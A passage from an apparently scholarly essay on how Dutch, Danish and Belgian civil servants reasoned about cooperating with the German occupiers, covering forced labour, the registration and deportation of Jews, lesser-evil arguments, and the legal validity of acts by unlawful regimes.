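They also disagreed about whom they worked for. Koopmans found three incompatible views in what senior officials told the parliamentary inquiry after the war:

- One secretary-general, Tenkink, considered himself under the authority of the government in London and believed that he was standing in for his absent minister.
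- Another senior official, Hooykaas, thought that the occupation had temporarily turned Dutch officials into German ones, so that the secretaries-general exercised German authority.
- Van Poelje, the secretary-general of education, thought he had to serve both the occupier and the Netherlands. But he refused to equate the Netherlands with the government in London, because Dutch law gave him his own responsibility as head of the ministry.

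The benefit test works differently under each of these views. Tenkink could in theory have asked London to decide a difficult case, while Van Poelje had to decide for himself what the country's interest was. It is hard to see how the test could apply on Hooykaas's view, since an official exercising German authority can hardly treat a benefit to Germany as a reason to resign. The directives supported Tenkink's view, because they stated that the Dutch government remained the lawful authority.

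Koopmans found no evidence that the officials ever discussed this disagreement, in the meetings of the secretaries-general or elsewhere, although the secretaries-general met 92 times in 1940. They never voted at these meetings, and many resented the ministers who had left for England. According to the secretary who took the minutes, members scornfully remarked more than once that it was easy for the government in London to talk.

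### The Commentary of 1943

The government in London did not issue a fuller interpretation of the directives, known as the Commentary, until October 1943. Bosch van Rosenthal, Van Holthe tot Echten and Verzijl, whom Bakker describes as dismissed senior officials, wrote it in the occupied Netherlands. Bosch van Rosenthal had been the Queen's Commissioner in Utrecht, and had called the government's answer to the Commissioners in 1940 "a rather feeble note". Gerbrandy, by now prime minister, announced on the radio that the government agreed with the Commentary. Broadcasts followed on 2 and 21 October.

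The Commentary listed matters in which officials must not cooperate under any circumstances, including the conscription of workers for Germany, the persecution of the Jews and the taking of hostages. Article 8 expressly forbade taking part in the persecution. For these tasks, officials no longer had to estimate how much their work helped Germany, or whether the majority's gain outweighed a minority's loss, which was a clear improvement on the benefit test. They still faced the older difficulty with everything else, since most ordinary economic work also helped the German war effort in some way.

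But the Commentary came more than a year after the deportations began, and Bakker concludes that it had no effect. By his count, the Germans deported another 16,000 Jews after the broadcasts. He suggests that officials may have felt no urgency, or that the new rules conflicted with the policy of the secretaries-general. By then the secretaries-general also provided little collective leadership to put the rules into practice. They met only 26 times in 1943, and not at all after October.

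## How routine administration becomes complicity

By the time the Commentary of 1943 told officials not to help conscript workers or persecute Jews, Dutch ministries had been helping with both for about three years. Few of the officials involved were Nazis, and much of the work had looked ordinary when they started it.

Complicity means bearing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it. A clerk who posts the call-up letters for a forced-labour scheme contributes to it, even if the German occupiers ordered the scheme and guard the workers. How much the clerk is to blame depends on what they knew or could have found out, and on what else they could have done.

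Complicity through routine administration falls between ideological collaboration and acting under direct threat. Ideological collaborators, such as members of the Dutch Nazi party, shared the occupier's aims. Officials under direct threat contributed but had hardly any choice. Most Dutch officials did not want the outcome, but nobody was directly threatening them when they signed.

Many Dutch officials thought they could avoid blame by leaving the decision to someone else. Koopmans replies that "responsibility" has two meanings. In the legal sense, it belongs to an office, so an official can decline it or pass it on. In the ethical sense, an official who carries out another person's decision still has to answer for it to the people affected. He writes that nobody would accept the excuse "I only carried it out" for genocide, but that people would accept it from an official carrying out a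 decision on whether to prosecute him, a Leiden professor, for obscene remarks at a teach-in. He admits that the line between such cases is hard to draw, but does not accept that it was as flexible as the Dutch administration assumed.

### From unemployment relief to forced labour

An average of 414,500 people were unemployed in the Netherlands in 1936. Germany's economy was recovering, and from 1937 it had jobs for some of them, but few wanted to go. Under Dutch rules, people who turned down "suitable work" could lose their benefits and their place in work-relief schemes. Officials in The Hague began telling the provinces that jobs in Germany were suitable, and in early 1938 the minister of social affairs made this official policy, starting with peat workers in Drenthe. Municipalities were reluctant, trade unions protested and Social Democrats objected in parliament. The officials in charge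 of job placement dismissed the political objections. They had visited German firms and found that the firms respected the workers' religious and political freedom.

By 1938 Germany had been a dictatorship for five years, so this finding should have made them suspicious. But the two countries were at peace and the minister answered to parliament, so an official who applied the rule that year could reasonably see it as no worse than harsh social policy.

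When war broke out in September 1939, the Dutch minister told the director of the unemployment service orally that work in Germany no longer counted as suitable. He ordered the director to keep this quiet because the Netherlands was neutral. The director kept it so quiet that even the ministry's secretary-general never heard of it.

Dutch officials were discussing unemployment with the Germans by 17 May 1940, two days after the surrender. On 25 June the secretary-general told municipalities in a circular that work in Germany was generally suitable. Labour exchanges had to approach unemployed people, and those who refused the work would lose their support. The secretary-general did not know that he was contradicting his minister's instruction, and some subordinates who knew thought it wiser not to tell him.

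Those subordinates could not plead ignorance. Even officials who had never heard of the 1939 instruction knew that Germany was at war with their own government, and could work out that a Dutchman in a German factory might free a German for the army. A week later, on 2 July, another circular listed Jews among the people it deemed unfit for work in Germany because of their "physical and mental condition". Anyone who read it could see that the ministry was already applying German racial policy.

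Many municipalities obstructed the policy of sending people to work in Germany, and charities supported the families of men who refused to go. The ministry told them to stop this support and not to put "politics" before job placement. In September 1940 a State Labour Bureau took over job placement from the municipal exchanges. The Germans wanted complete centralisation, which the secretary-general had at first rejected as "un-Dutch". He gave way to avoid conflict and to keep the Germans from reorganising the exchanges themselves. Several of his closest colleagues had already favoured the plan. The reform was defensible in itself, but an official could also see that it weakened the municipalities, which had been the main obstacle to the policy.

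Workers were coming home from Germany without permission, and for two months the ministry had their ration cards withheld. In February 1941 Seyss-Inquart allowed the labour offices to compel people to work at an assigned place within the Netherlands. He had not consulted the ministry, but its officials ran the scheme. The head of the labour bureau decided who came under it, including men who had left jobs in Germany without a valid reason. Public prosecutors ordered these men to report to Dutch-run penal camps, and anyone who disobeyed risked six months in prison. Officials called this "compulsory work relief", although they realised it was really a punishment. By then, nobody administering the scheme could still believe that its only purpose was to find jobs for the unemployed.

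In spring 1942 Seyss-Inquart extended compulsory work to include work in Germany, although his own legal adviser had at first objected that this violated international law. Dutch officials had no say in the decision, but the directors of the regional labour offices could have guessed what was coming from German speeches at their meetings. The Germans then told the head of the labour bureau to conscript all workers not filling orders important to the war economy.

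Some directors protested and a few resigned. The Catholic directors resigned together after asking the archbishop for advice. They held out under strong German pressure until their own ministry told them that the situation had changed "thoroughly", because a German official would now sign the call-up form whenever a director objected. The ministry also appealed to them to stay in the interest of the fatherland. Most withdrew their resignations. They knew what the scheme was, since they had just resigned over it, and the change of signature made no difference to the worker who received the form. In April Germany demanded 30,000 metalworkers, and the organisation needed to find them was already in place.

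### The registration of Dutch Jews

The Netherlands had an unusually good population register before the war, and the officials who built it were proud of it. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, Methorst and Lentz (1936) described such a register as a collection of "paper people" that would give the authorities all the information they wanted about a person. Henri Methorst ran the national statistical office, and Jacob Lentz succeeded him as head of the State Inspectorate of Population Registers.

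The Germans had Dutch officials classified by descent before they registered the Jewish population. On 28 August 1940 Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner-general for administration and justice, banned the appointment or promotion of Jews in public service. The secretaries-general reluctantly decided to comply, according to their minutes, quoted at length in Presser's *Ondergang* (1965). A few days later they noticed that the constitution opened public office to every Dutch citizen, and concluded that they could not cooperate "in this form". The interior ministry still sent out the ban at the end of September.

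In October officials had to sign a form stating whether they were of Jewish descent. Fewer than ten of the more than 200,000 officials refused, according to Bakker's *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* (2020). More than 2,500 Jewish officials then lost their jobs. Officials could have foreseen the danger. A senior official at the finance ministry wrote at the time that they would one day be deeply ashamed of their conduct. But one of his Jewish colleagues begged him to sign, fearing that a refusal would make things harder for the Jews.

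That same month, Frederiks signed the decree that introduced an identity card for the whole population. Lentz designed the card, which carried a photograph and a fingerprint. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* mentions a background pattern in purple ink that became invisible under a quartz lamp. The card was harder to forge than any other in occupied Europe, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*, although Alice Cohn, a Jewish graphic artist working for the resistance, forged it and saved hundreds of people. Lentz's inspectorate also kept a receipt for every card, with a photograph and signature. Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* explains that this let the police check any card quickly.

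The order to register Jews came on 10 January 1941 and covered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Frederiks had seen a draft in October. He repeated the secretaries-general's objections in principle and hoped that the Germans would drop the order. But he also suggested that they could use the new identity cards for the purpose, and offered to help with practical difficulties if they went ahead. One of his heads of department later asked the Germans to let people register in writing, and questioned the need for a separate list of Jews, because tabs on the existing register cards would show "at first glance" who was Jewish.

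The Germans agreed to written registration, which they preferred anyway because it saved work. Presser sees this as typical of how they dealt with Dutch officials, who were satisfied with a small concession that left the measure intact. The registers also got tabs marked J for Jews and B for people of partly Jewish descent.

By 30 April 1941, 1,019 of the 1,050 municipalities had complied with the order. One mayor was late because his municipality did not subscribe to the official gazette. The Germans saw no reason to suspect any Dutch office of sabotage. On 27 August the central register contained 160,820 people, of whom 140,552 were classed as Jews, 14,549 as half-Jews and 5,719 as quarter-Jews. Wimmer recommended the register to the administration, the police and the courts as "a tool and a central information point".

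A registry clerk in January 1941 could not have known that Germany would murder the people on the list, but did know how Germany treated its own Jews and that Jewish colleagues in the Netherlands had just lost their jobs. In February, with registration under way, German police rounded up Jewish men in Amsterdam. The inspectorate soon had better evidence than almost anyone. Its report for October 1941 mentioned a need for statistics on Jews who had died since registering. Presser points out that many of them were men in the prime of life who had died in the Mauthausen concentration camp.

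Lentz did more than pass on forms. In early 1942 he warned the Germans that the general register listed people with names such as Kohn and Levy who had not registered as Jews. By July, when the deportations began, his inspectorate was willing to search the whole register by religion, family ties and the sound of people's names. In October he thanked the Germans for their trust and hoped to keep it.

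About 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands died in the Holocaust. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson 2001) gives a death rate of 73 percent for the Netherlands, compared with 40 percent for Belgium and 25 percent for France. These countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the Dutch population register mattered. The paper's better argument is that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because they avoided registration. That explanation is uncertain too, since the historian Presser could not trace anyone who had failed to register.

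In his memoirs, which Rood judges unreliable in *Lentz* (2022), Lentz claimed that the Germans would have carried out their measures without the register, with police searching house after house and driving people out at bayonet point. But searches on that scale would have taken far more police than Germany had in the country and given people more time to hide.

### Habit, ambition and fear

Koopmans traces much of this behaviour to the officials' own ambitions. Under the occupation, a secretary-general's signature was enough to bring in reforms that officials had prepared before the war, such as the decree on health insurance funds and central job placement. Officials who had waited ten years to tackle unemployment were slow to ask why the Germans wanted the unemployed.

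Specialisation made this worse, because people who had worked on a single problem all their lives could no longer judge its importance against anything else and trusted other specialists too readily. The Germans, citing the British jurist Oppenheim, argued that the Hague ban on forcing people into military operations did not cover preparations such as work on airfields. The foreign ministry's legal expert agreed, and the other ministries followed him without asking anyone else, although the 1937 directives had taken the opposite view.

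Dutch officials had also learned to stay out of politics. Koopmans thinks that several generations of such neutrality prepare officials to accept any political authority. In January 1942 a regional labour director objected to placing unemployed Jews in separate work-relief projects. The head of the labour bureau answered that the director's job was only to carry out the instruction, not to judge it. Professional pride had a similar effect when the Germans ordered the registration of Jews, which Dutch officials carried out almost without error.

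These explanations fit a ministry better than they fit Lentz. Rood doubts the usual picture of him as an unthinking cog, and asks why such an obedient man never listened to his wife and daughter, who turned against his work. Rood thinks Lentz made a deliberate choice. The warning about the Kohns and Levys supports this, because someone who merely followed orders could have left those names alone.

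Fear is the obvious alternative explanation. Koopmans deliberately leaves courage and fear out of his study, so it cannot show that they mattered little. They seem to have mattered less early in the occupation than later. In the summer of 1940, the ministry of social affairs put more pressure on Dutch municipalities than the Germans appear to have put on the ministry, and Seyss-Inquart had told the secretaries-general they were free to resign.

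Refusing became much more dangerous later, above all for the police. Four military policemen in Grootegast who would not cooperate ended up in German camps, where two died. In Utrecht, about 180 members of the police force registered objections to arresting Jews in February 1943. Their chief had threatened dismissal, and after he spoke to them only fifteen held firm. Lentz himself asked to resign in 1943 and was refused, as EHRI's *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz* records. Fear and pressure can therefore explain why some officials carried on in 1943, but they are a poor explanation for why the ministries began building the system in 1940.

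### The work booklet and the mayors

The ministry that ran the penal camps also blocked a German plan for years. Germany had introduced a compulsory work booklet in 1935 to help direct its labour force. Dutch officials liked the idea, drafted a law in 1936 and revived it after the invasion. One of them called the booklet "a kind of gift from God". The finance ministry objected to the cost, so the draft did not reach the Germans until October 1941. The Germans were so enthusiastic about it that the Dutch officials became suspicious.

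When the Germans proposed that a Dutch Nazi should finish the draft, the ministry quickly gave it to a reliable official of its own. Koopmans writes that for several years this man found a problem for every solution, and the booklet never appeared. This took the same thoroughness that had made the registration of Jews so complete. His method suited a new scheme that could not start without a finished text, but it would have been less useful against an order to send in existing cards.

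Several mayors, mostly in the north, refused more openly. In December 1941 they would not pass on a German instruction for Dutch police to arrest men who had left their jobs in Germany and take them to the Amersfoort camp. Frederiks supported the mayors, and the German security police had to make the arrests themselves.

A larger conflict began in late 1942, when Berlin planned to put entire age groups of Dutch men to work in Germany and needed their names from the population registers. The interior ministry insisted on following the correct procedure and asking the mayors, who refused in large numbers. Two Dutch ministries and two German offices then argued over who was in charge, and Lentz hardly knew whom to obey. The underground press reported the quarrel and told registry clerks how best to sabotage the work. Frederiks threatened several times to resign but eventually let Lentz's inspectorate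 act on the orders of the ministry of social affairs, though only to give German labour officials access to the municipal registers. The mayors had delayed the Germans and forced them to do more of the work themselves, but had not kept them out of the registers.

No mayor is known to have protested when the same registers were used against Jews in 1941. Koopmans suggests that this experience may have taught officials to see the danger of the new plan in time. The war had also turned against Germany by late 1942. A less flattering explanation is that the new plan threatened young men in almost every Dutch family, whereas 483 municipalities had reported in 1941 that they had no Jews to register.

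## The argument for cooperating to prevent worse, in Denmark and Belgium

The Dutch ministry of social affairs centralised the labour exchanges in 1940 partly to keep the Germans from doing it. This is a lesser-evil argument, which holds that an official should stay and cooperate because whoever took over the post would do more harm. Unlike the benefit test of 1937, it compares the official with a replacement. An official can use it to defend almost anything, as long as the replacement would have done worse.

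Leaders in Denmark and Belgium based their policy on this argument. Denmark is the best case for the argument, because the country kept its elected government for more than three years of German occupation and nearly all its Jews survived. Belgian officials reasoned much the same way but achieved far less.

### Four premises

The argument begins with the claim that someone worse would take the post. This was often plausible in occupied countries, where local fascists were waiting for vacancies. But even if the claim is true when any one official resigns, it can be false when they all do. Imagine a ministry with 100 officials and an occupier with ten willing replacements. If one official resigns, the occupier fills the post the same week. If all of them resign, 90 posts stay empty. If each official considers only their own case, all 100 stay, and the occupier gets a full ministry it could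 not have staffed itself.

The next premise is that the current officeholder can restrain the occupier. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, examines it through two lawyers who stayed in office in Nazi Germany, Bernhard Lösener and Helmuth James von Moltke. Both could claim to have made some evils smaller. Luban contrasts their claims with the view of the philosopher Hannah Arendt that officials who stay for this reason deceive themselves, because obedience is support whatever the motive. She is right that obedience is support, so an official who obeys nine orders to block the tenth has supported the regime nine times. Whether the official should have stayed also depends on what the tenth order was and whether the official really blocked it.

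In *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a response to Luban, Bilsky and Davidson accept his question of whether lawyers who stay can do any good, but find his approach too individualist. They want to examine the structure in which the lawyers worked as well as their choices. The ministry of 100 officials shows why, because nobody can see the harm done by staying if they look at only one official.

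Officials also argue that services would fail without them. This is a good reason to keep a water company running, but it does not justify every task the same office carries out. It also fits badly with the claim that someone worse would take over, because a replacement would probably keep the service running, and without one there is no worse successor to fear. An official can make both claims only if the replacement would be willing to do harm and bad at the rest of the job. Such people existed, but the official has to show that one of them was likely to get the post.

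Finally, the official has to notice when staying starts to do more harm than good. Luban warns that staying can inure officials to wrongdoing, and that their presence helps to inure others. An official who has already dismissed Jewish colleagues may see a list of names as a small further step. Setting a limit in advance helps only if the official keeps to it, and Frederiks had dropped his by March 1942.

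### Denmark under its own government

German troops invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, and Danish forces stopped fighting the same morning. Germany promised to respect the country's territory and political independence. The Danish foreign minister, P. Munch, protested formally but agreed to take account of the new situation. According to Holbraad's *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (2017), the two governments then dealt with each other through the Danish foreign ministry, as if Denmark were still sovereign. The king, parliament, courts, police and even the army carried on.

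Danish leaders wanted to avoid direct German rule or a government of Danish Nazis, but they disagreed about how much to offer. Vilhelm Buhl, the finance minister, wanted to concede only what the Germans forced them to. Erik Scavenius, who became foreign minister in July 1940, preferred to make offers early, because he expected Germany to win the war and dominate Europe. When Germany proposed a customs and monetary union that summer, Scavenius wanted to negotiate. Most of the other ministers, the party representatives and the king opposed the plan, as did some business interests in Germany, and the talks ended. So refusing was sometimes possible, even when Germany was at its strongest.

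A dispute over airfields was closer to what the lesser-evil argument describes. Germany planned to build them in Jutland with its own companies, using German workers or conscripted Danes. The Danish government persuaded Danish contractors to do the work instead. This kept many German workers out of the country, gave jobs to unemployed Danes and left the government with some control. Germany still got its airfields, and the costs were charged to a special state-guaranteed account at the Danish National Bank.

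After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it demanded that Denmark intern its leading communists. Danish police began arresting them at once, before any law allowed it. The Germans also demanded a new justice minister, and the police commissioner, Eigil Thune Jacobsen, took the post. He prepared the law of 22 August 1941, which banned communist activity and allowed the state to detain people whose conduct suggested they might engage in it.

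Thune Jacobsen wanted to keep the administration of justice in Danish hands. He believed that if Danish courts and police acted firmly, the Germans would not step in with harsher measures. His reasons were sincere, but the Social Democrats, the largest governing party, also had an interest in the result because the communists were competing with them for the loyalty of union members. When officials call a sacrifice necessary, it is worth asking whether they would have made it if the victims had been their own supporters.

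**The crisis of November 1942.** Hitler was already dissatisfied with Denmark when he sent King Christian X a birthday telegram and found the reply too curt. Germany recalled its envoy and demanded a new government that included people close to National Socialism. Werner Best, the SS expert who had ranked methods of occupation in 1941, arrived as Germany's representative and insisted that Scavenius become prime minister.

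An inquiry published by Folketinget (1948), the lower house of the Danish parliament, describes how the parties gave way. The Social Democrats, the Radical Liberals and the small Justice Party would accept Scavenius if all five cooperating parties agreed. Most Conservatives voted against him, and most Liberals were also opposed. The crown prince, standing in for his sick father, then told the party leaders that Denmark could lose both its parliament and its monarchy if they refused. The Conservatives and Liberals had agreed by about one o'clock on Sunday morning. The Germans dropped their demand for Nazi sympathisers in the cabinet, and most of the old ministers kept their posts.

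Before the parties decided, ministers had asked Scavenius what he would do if Germany demanded laws against the Jews. He said he would oppose them, but was prepared to limit Jews' promotion and radio appearances. Bjerre (2018), in *Excluding the Jews*, found that the government did make this kind of concession, accepting more and more informal German demands as the war went on. From early 1943 it kept Jews out of higher public posts and the police without legislation. A minority in the government was prepared to accept formal anti-Jewish laws, but the majority's refusal held.

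The Germans allowed a parliamentary election in March 1943. Turnout was 89.5 percent, and the coalition parties won 95 percent of the vote, while the Danish Nazis won three seats. Holbraad notes that people saw the result as a victory for cooperation. But the communists could not stand, and the party leaders had carefully distanced themselves from Scavenius during the campaign, so the vote was as much for Danish democracy as for his policy.

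That summer, strikes and sabotage spread. On 21 August the government and the party representatives publicly appealed for calm. A week later, Germany demanded a state of emergency, special courts and the death penalty for sabotage, and both refused. Scavenius and Thune Jacobsen had hoped until the end to avoid a break, and the king remarked that it had come too soon. The government did keep to a limit, but only after the strikers had forced it to choose.

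### Government by permanent secretaries

At four in the morning on 29 August 1943, a German official brought Scavenius a letter from General Hermann von Hanneken, the commander of the German troops. Hanneken declared a military state of emergency and transferred executive power to his forces, by analogy with articles 42 to 45 of the Hague Regulations. He also dissolved the Danish army. At noon he met the heads of the Danish administration to find out their views.

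The ministers submitted their resignation and stopped work, and parliament no longer functioned. The permanent secretaries, Denmark's equivalent of the Dutch secretaries-general, took charge of their ministries. They could cite a statement, reprinted by Folketinget, in which the departing ministers said they expected all state officials to stay at their posts, keep working for the good of the country and avoid friction with the German authorities. The king wrote "approved" on the statement on 30 August.

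This was enough for ordinary business under existing laws, but it did not give permanent secretaries the power to make new laws, which belonged to the king and parliament. For that, they relied on constitutional necessity, because the country could not go without new rules on matters such as prices and supplies, and the bodies that normally made them could not act. The permanent secretaries therefore issued decrees with the force of law, each in the field of their own ministry.

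Necessity is a reasonable basis for a wartime decree on bread prices, but it gives officials a lot of discretion, because the people who claim it also decide how far it extends. Leading politicians discreetly supervised the permanent secretaries, which was better than nothing, but voters could not see what the politicians had approved.

Denmark now had no prime minister, and Nils Svenningsen, the permanent secretary of the foreign ministry, became its chief negotiator with Best. He had drafted most of Scavenius's statements and fully believed in cooperation. Holbraad writes that Svenningsen never understood the motives behind sabotage. He also never forgave Henrik Kauffmann, the Danish envoy in Washington, for what he saw as disloyalty to the ministry. Kauffmann had declared his legation independent of occupied Copenhagen and signed an agreement with the United States on the defence of Greenland.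 He could reply that a ministry under German control was no longer free to decide what loyalty to it required.

The permanent secretaries did refuse some things. They never introduced the death penalty for sabotage, which the ministers had rejected, and they passed no laws against the Jews. They also left the political post of prime minister empty, so the Germans could not present them as a new Danish government.

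The communists whom Danish police had arrested to keep the matter in Danish hands were still in the Horserød internment camp when the government fell. Thune Jacobsen told the inquiry that he had raised the question of freeing them at the ministers' last meeting, but it is not in the minutes and Scavenius did not remember hearing it. Scavenius thought releasing them would have been too risky and would have endangered the permanent secretaries' position. The Germans took over the camp and, because of the earlier arrests, did not have to look for the communists. They later deported about 150 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp.

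### The Danish Jews in autumn 1943

Best had protected the Jews for as long as he needed the Danish government. In April 1943 he warned Berlin that measures against them would jeopardise cooperation, according to the *List of Documents* from an edition of sources on Denmark and Norway. On 8 September, ten days after the government fell, he proposed acting against the Jews during the state of emergency, in a telegram published by Jewish Virtual Library as *Best Proposes the Persecution and Deportation of Danish Jews*. By 20 September Hitler had agreed in principle, according to a German military message published by Harvard Law School.

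Svenningsen still trusted in negotiation. On 25 September he advised representatives of the Jewish community that Jews should not leave in large numbers. As the danger became clearer, the permanent secretaries discussed whether the Danish authorities should themselves intern the Jews to prevent their deportation. Svenningsen was willing to offer this to Best. The Jews would at least have stayed in Denmark, under Danish guards and probably in tolerable conditions.

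All four premises of the lesser-evil argument seemed to support the plan. The Germans would certainly have been worse jailers, Danish officials hoped to restrain them, Danish staff would have looked after the prisoners better, and the permanent secretaries could tell themselves that they would stop if Germany demanded more. But Danish police would have had to arrest thousands of people who had broken no law, and the Germans could have seized the camps at any time, as they had seized Horserød a month earlier. In the end, the Germans went ahead with their own raid.

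Michael Mogensen's chapter in *Denmark and the Holocaust*, edited by Jensen and Jensen (2003), describes how Best leaked the plan to a German attaché, Georg Duckwitz, who warned his Danish contacts on 28 September. On the night of 1 October, about 1,800 German police searched for Jews across the country and found only 284, because most of the others had left their homes. They caught another 190 over the following weeks. Of the 474 people they deported to the Theresienstadt ghetto, 53 died. More than 30 others died trying to escape, but over 7,000 reached Sweden, mostly in fishing boats.

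Danish institutions that had survived by cooperating now helped people break the rules. The coast guard employed more than 1,000 people to prevent illegal departures, but many of its officers let refugees leave or helped them board. The German security police arrested 57 helpers in October but handed them over to the Danish authorities. Danish courts could sentence them to at most three months in prison, and most received little or no punishment.

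On 4 October Svenningsen told Best that Danish officials were outraged but were unlikely to give up their posts as long as the Germans took no new extreme measures against the Jews. Best replied that he did not regret the escapes and assured the Danes that there would be no further action. Svenningsen had used the officials' continued work to bargain, which Frederiks failed to do in his letter of 1942. But he did so only after the raid, and the threat did not bring back the people the Germans had already deported.

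### The arrest of the police

The Germans increasingly distrusted the Danish police and removed them on 19 September 1944 (date from Folketinget, 1954). They arrested about 2,000 policemen and deported them to camps in Germany. In Copenhagen they set up an auxiliary force called Hipo, with about 550 uniformed Danes under German control. Its members shot people at random and tortured prisoners.

Hipo is good evidence that a replacement can be far worse. But staying does not always prevent one, since the Germans replaced the Danish police even though they had not resigned. Most of the permanent secretaries considered resigning in protest, but trade unions and employers pressed them to stay and keep negotiating, and they did. Their threat to resign was less credible afterwards, because Best had seen them stay after the Germans deported both Jews and policemen.

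### Belgium's changing committee

When the Belgian ministers left for France on 16 May 1940, they put the secretaries-general in charge of the administration. The Committee of Secretaries-General called its approach *moindre mal*, "lesser evil". Its members remembered the First World War, when many Belgians refused to work for the Germans, and the Germans responded with reprisals and took over much of the daily administration. The committee hoped limited cooperation would keep the Germans out of the ministries this time and prevent them from deporting workers again.

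The committee began with five members. Five more joined in August 1940, including Victor Leemans at economic affairs, who sympathised with authoritarian ideas and soon led a group that wanted closer collaboration. His main opponent was Ernst de Bunswyck at justice, who wanted to stay strictly within Belgian law. In early 1941 the Germans forced a larger reshuffle. They dismissed the committee's president, Alexandre Delmer, on 31 March, and Gérard Romsée, a member of a pro-Nazi Flemish party, took over the interior ministry. In 1942 Romsée was giving mayors' posts to pro-German politicians and had appointed a friend to run the police.

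The Germans therefore got the worse officials they wanted without waiting for the better ones to resign. The remaining moderates could argue that their own departure would make things worse, and each may have been right. But by staying they also helped the committee look like a Belgian authority while Romsée and Leemans used it for German purposes. A moderate in that position needs to consider how his presence helps the committee as a whole, as well as who would replace him.

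Until August 1943, Best had to bargain with the Danish parliament over who would be in the government. The parties could jointly reject a list of ministers, and the Germans knew that this might end an arrangement they valued. An official who stays to keep out someone worse needs some protection against dismissal. The Belgian secretaries-general had weak protection because they had no parliament to back them.

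The committee announced in October 1940 that it would not enforce measures against the Jews. But it did not resist when the German military government introduced them, and it did not tell Belgian police and officials to refuse to take part. When the round-ups began in 1942, each local office had to decide for itself. The committee's members had mostly avoided direct involvement, but their refusal protected few people because it never reached the officials doing the work.

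Some members also created a national labour office. The committee had most wanted to prevent the deportation of Belgian workers, and it delayed this by about two years, a real gain for workers who stayed at home in the meantime. But from October 1942, the Germans used the office to organise the deportations.

### Whether cooperation saved Denmark

Scavenius told the inquiry that keeping Denmark's special status until August 1943 had been decisive for the country's relatively good fortune in the war. He pointed to the Netherlands, where he said 200,000 people had died. But Dutch officials had cooperated too, often very thoroughly, which weakens the comparison. At least part of the difference lay in what Germany wanted from each country. It had occupied Denmark almost without a fight, needed its food and liked to show it off as a model of peaceful occupation.

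Historians have disagreed about this since 1945. Many early historians of the occupation identified with the resistance and described a country that increasingly supported it. Holbraad describes later waves of scholars who were more sympathetic to cooperation, and finds that most historians are now inclined to justify it within limits.

The rescue of the Jews has produced the sharpest disagreement. In a 1969 book, Leni Yahil attributed it to the Danes' high moral standards and love of democracy. Mogensen considers this idealised. He mentions that the crossing cost an average of 2,000 kroner per person when demand was highest, when industrial workers earned about 2 kroner an hour. More importantly, he found that the Germans hardly tried to stop the boats. They caught none of the 600 to 700 transports of Jews at sea. Their navy had moved its patrol boats to minesweeping, and most of the order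 police in Copenhagen took no part in the search.

The exception was Hans Juhl, a Gestapo officer in Elsinore who hunted refugees with a handful of men. More than half of the arrests after the raid were in his district. If other German officers had been as zealous, far fewer people would have escaped. Keren-Carmel also argues that the Germans knowingly ignored the escapes, and that the rescue's success followed from the cooperative relationship between the two countries.

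This is strong evidence that German policy was necessary for the rescue, but the policy was not enough by itself. Best could let the Jews escape only because Danes hid them and took them across the water, and because Sweden accepted them. Mogensen thinks both Danes and Sweden would have been less willing to help before 1943. By delaying persecution until then, cooperation probably saved many lives, though its supporters could not have known in 1940 how useful the delay would be.

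German policy also depended on what Danish leaders would accept. They had made clear early on that they would not pass laws against the Jews, and German diplomats kept the subject out of negotiations for three years because they feared the Danish government would resign. The same leaders set no such condition for the communists. Germany got them interned within weeks of asking, and the government stayed in office.

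## Whether an unlawful regime's acts are valid, and who answers for them

The Danish permanent secretaries governed through decrees that the constitution gave them no power to make, and Danes lived under those decrees until the occupation ended. Such rule raises three separate questions: whether the regime is lawful, whether its officials' acts are valid, and who is responsible for the harm they do. Marriages performed by an unlawful regime's registrars can still be valid, and a state can owe money to people harmed by a void decree.

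South Africa administered Namibia under an international mandate and stayed after the United Nations ended the mandate. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court, found in an opinion that South Africa's presence was illegal and that its official acts on Namibia's behalf were invalid. It made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because refusing to recognise these would only hurt the people who lived there. South Africa also remained responsible for what it did in Namibia. The Court held that a state's liability for acts that affect other states depends on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". Otherwise a government could escape its obligations by ruling without any right to do so.

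### Why marriages usually stand

If judges declared every act of a usurper void, they would mostly harm ordinary people. A widow might not inherit because her marriage was no longer valid, and a pensioner might have to repay years of pension, while the usurper would lose nothing. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave another reason to let some of these acts stand. He thought the lawful ruler would probably prefer people to obey the usurper temporarily than see the laws and courts collapse. On this view, officials who keep ordinary life going have the lawful ruler's implied permission.

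American judges turned this idea into a working rule after the Civil War. The secessionist government of Texas had sold US bonds belonging to the state, and Texas later sued to recover them. Oxford University Press' *Texas v White* explains that if the sale was open to question, so were the marriage licences the same government had granted and the wills it had executed. In the Supreme Court's *Texas V. White*, decided in April 1869, Chief Justice Salmon Chase called secession and the laws that gave effect to it "absolutely null". But he treated acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" as generally valid, such as laws that protected marriage, governed inheritance and the transfer of property, or gave people a remedy for injuries. He treated acts that supported the rebellion or were meant to defeat citizens' just rights as generally void.

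Later American cases involved transactions that were harder to classify. The Supreme Court upheld a sale of land in Alabama for Confederate money, but it held that bonds Arkansas had issued to support the rebellion were void. It distinguished submitting to a force that people could not control from "voluntarily aiding to create that force". By 1898 it considered transactions blameless if they had only "indirectly or remotely" promoted the rebel government's ends, unless the people involved had actually intended to further the rebellion.

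The American judges disregarded remote help, which partly answers the objection to the Dutch benefit test that almost any useful work helps an occupier. But a test of intention is too lenient on officials, because it excuses a registry clerk who intends no harm but never asks why the occupier wants a list.

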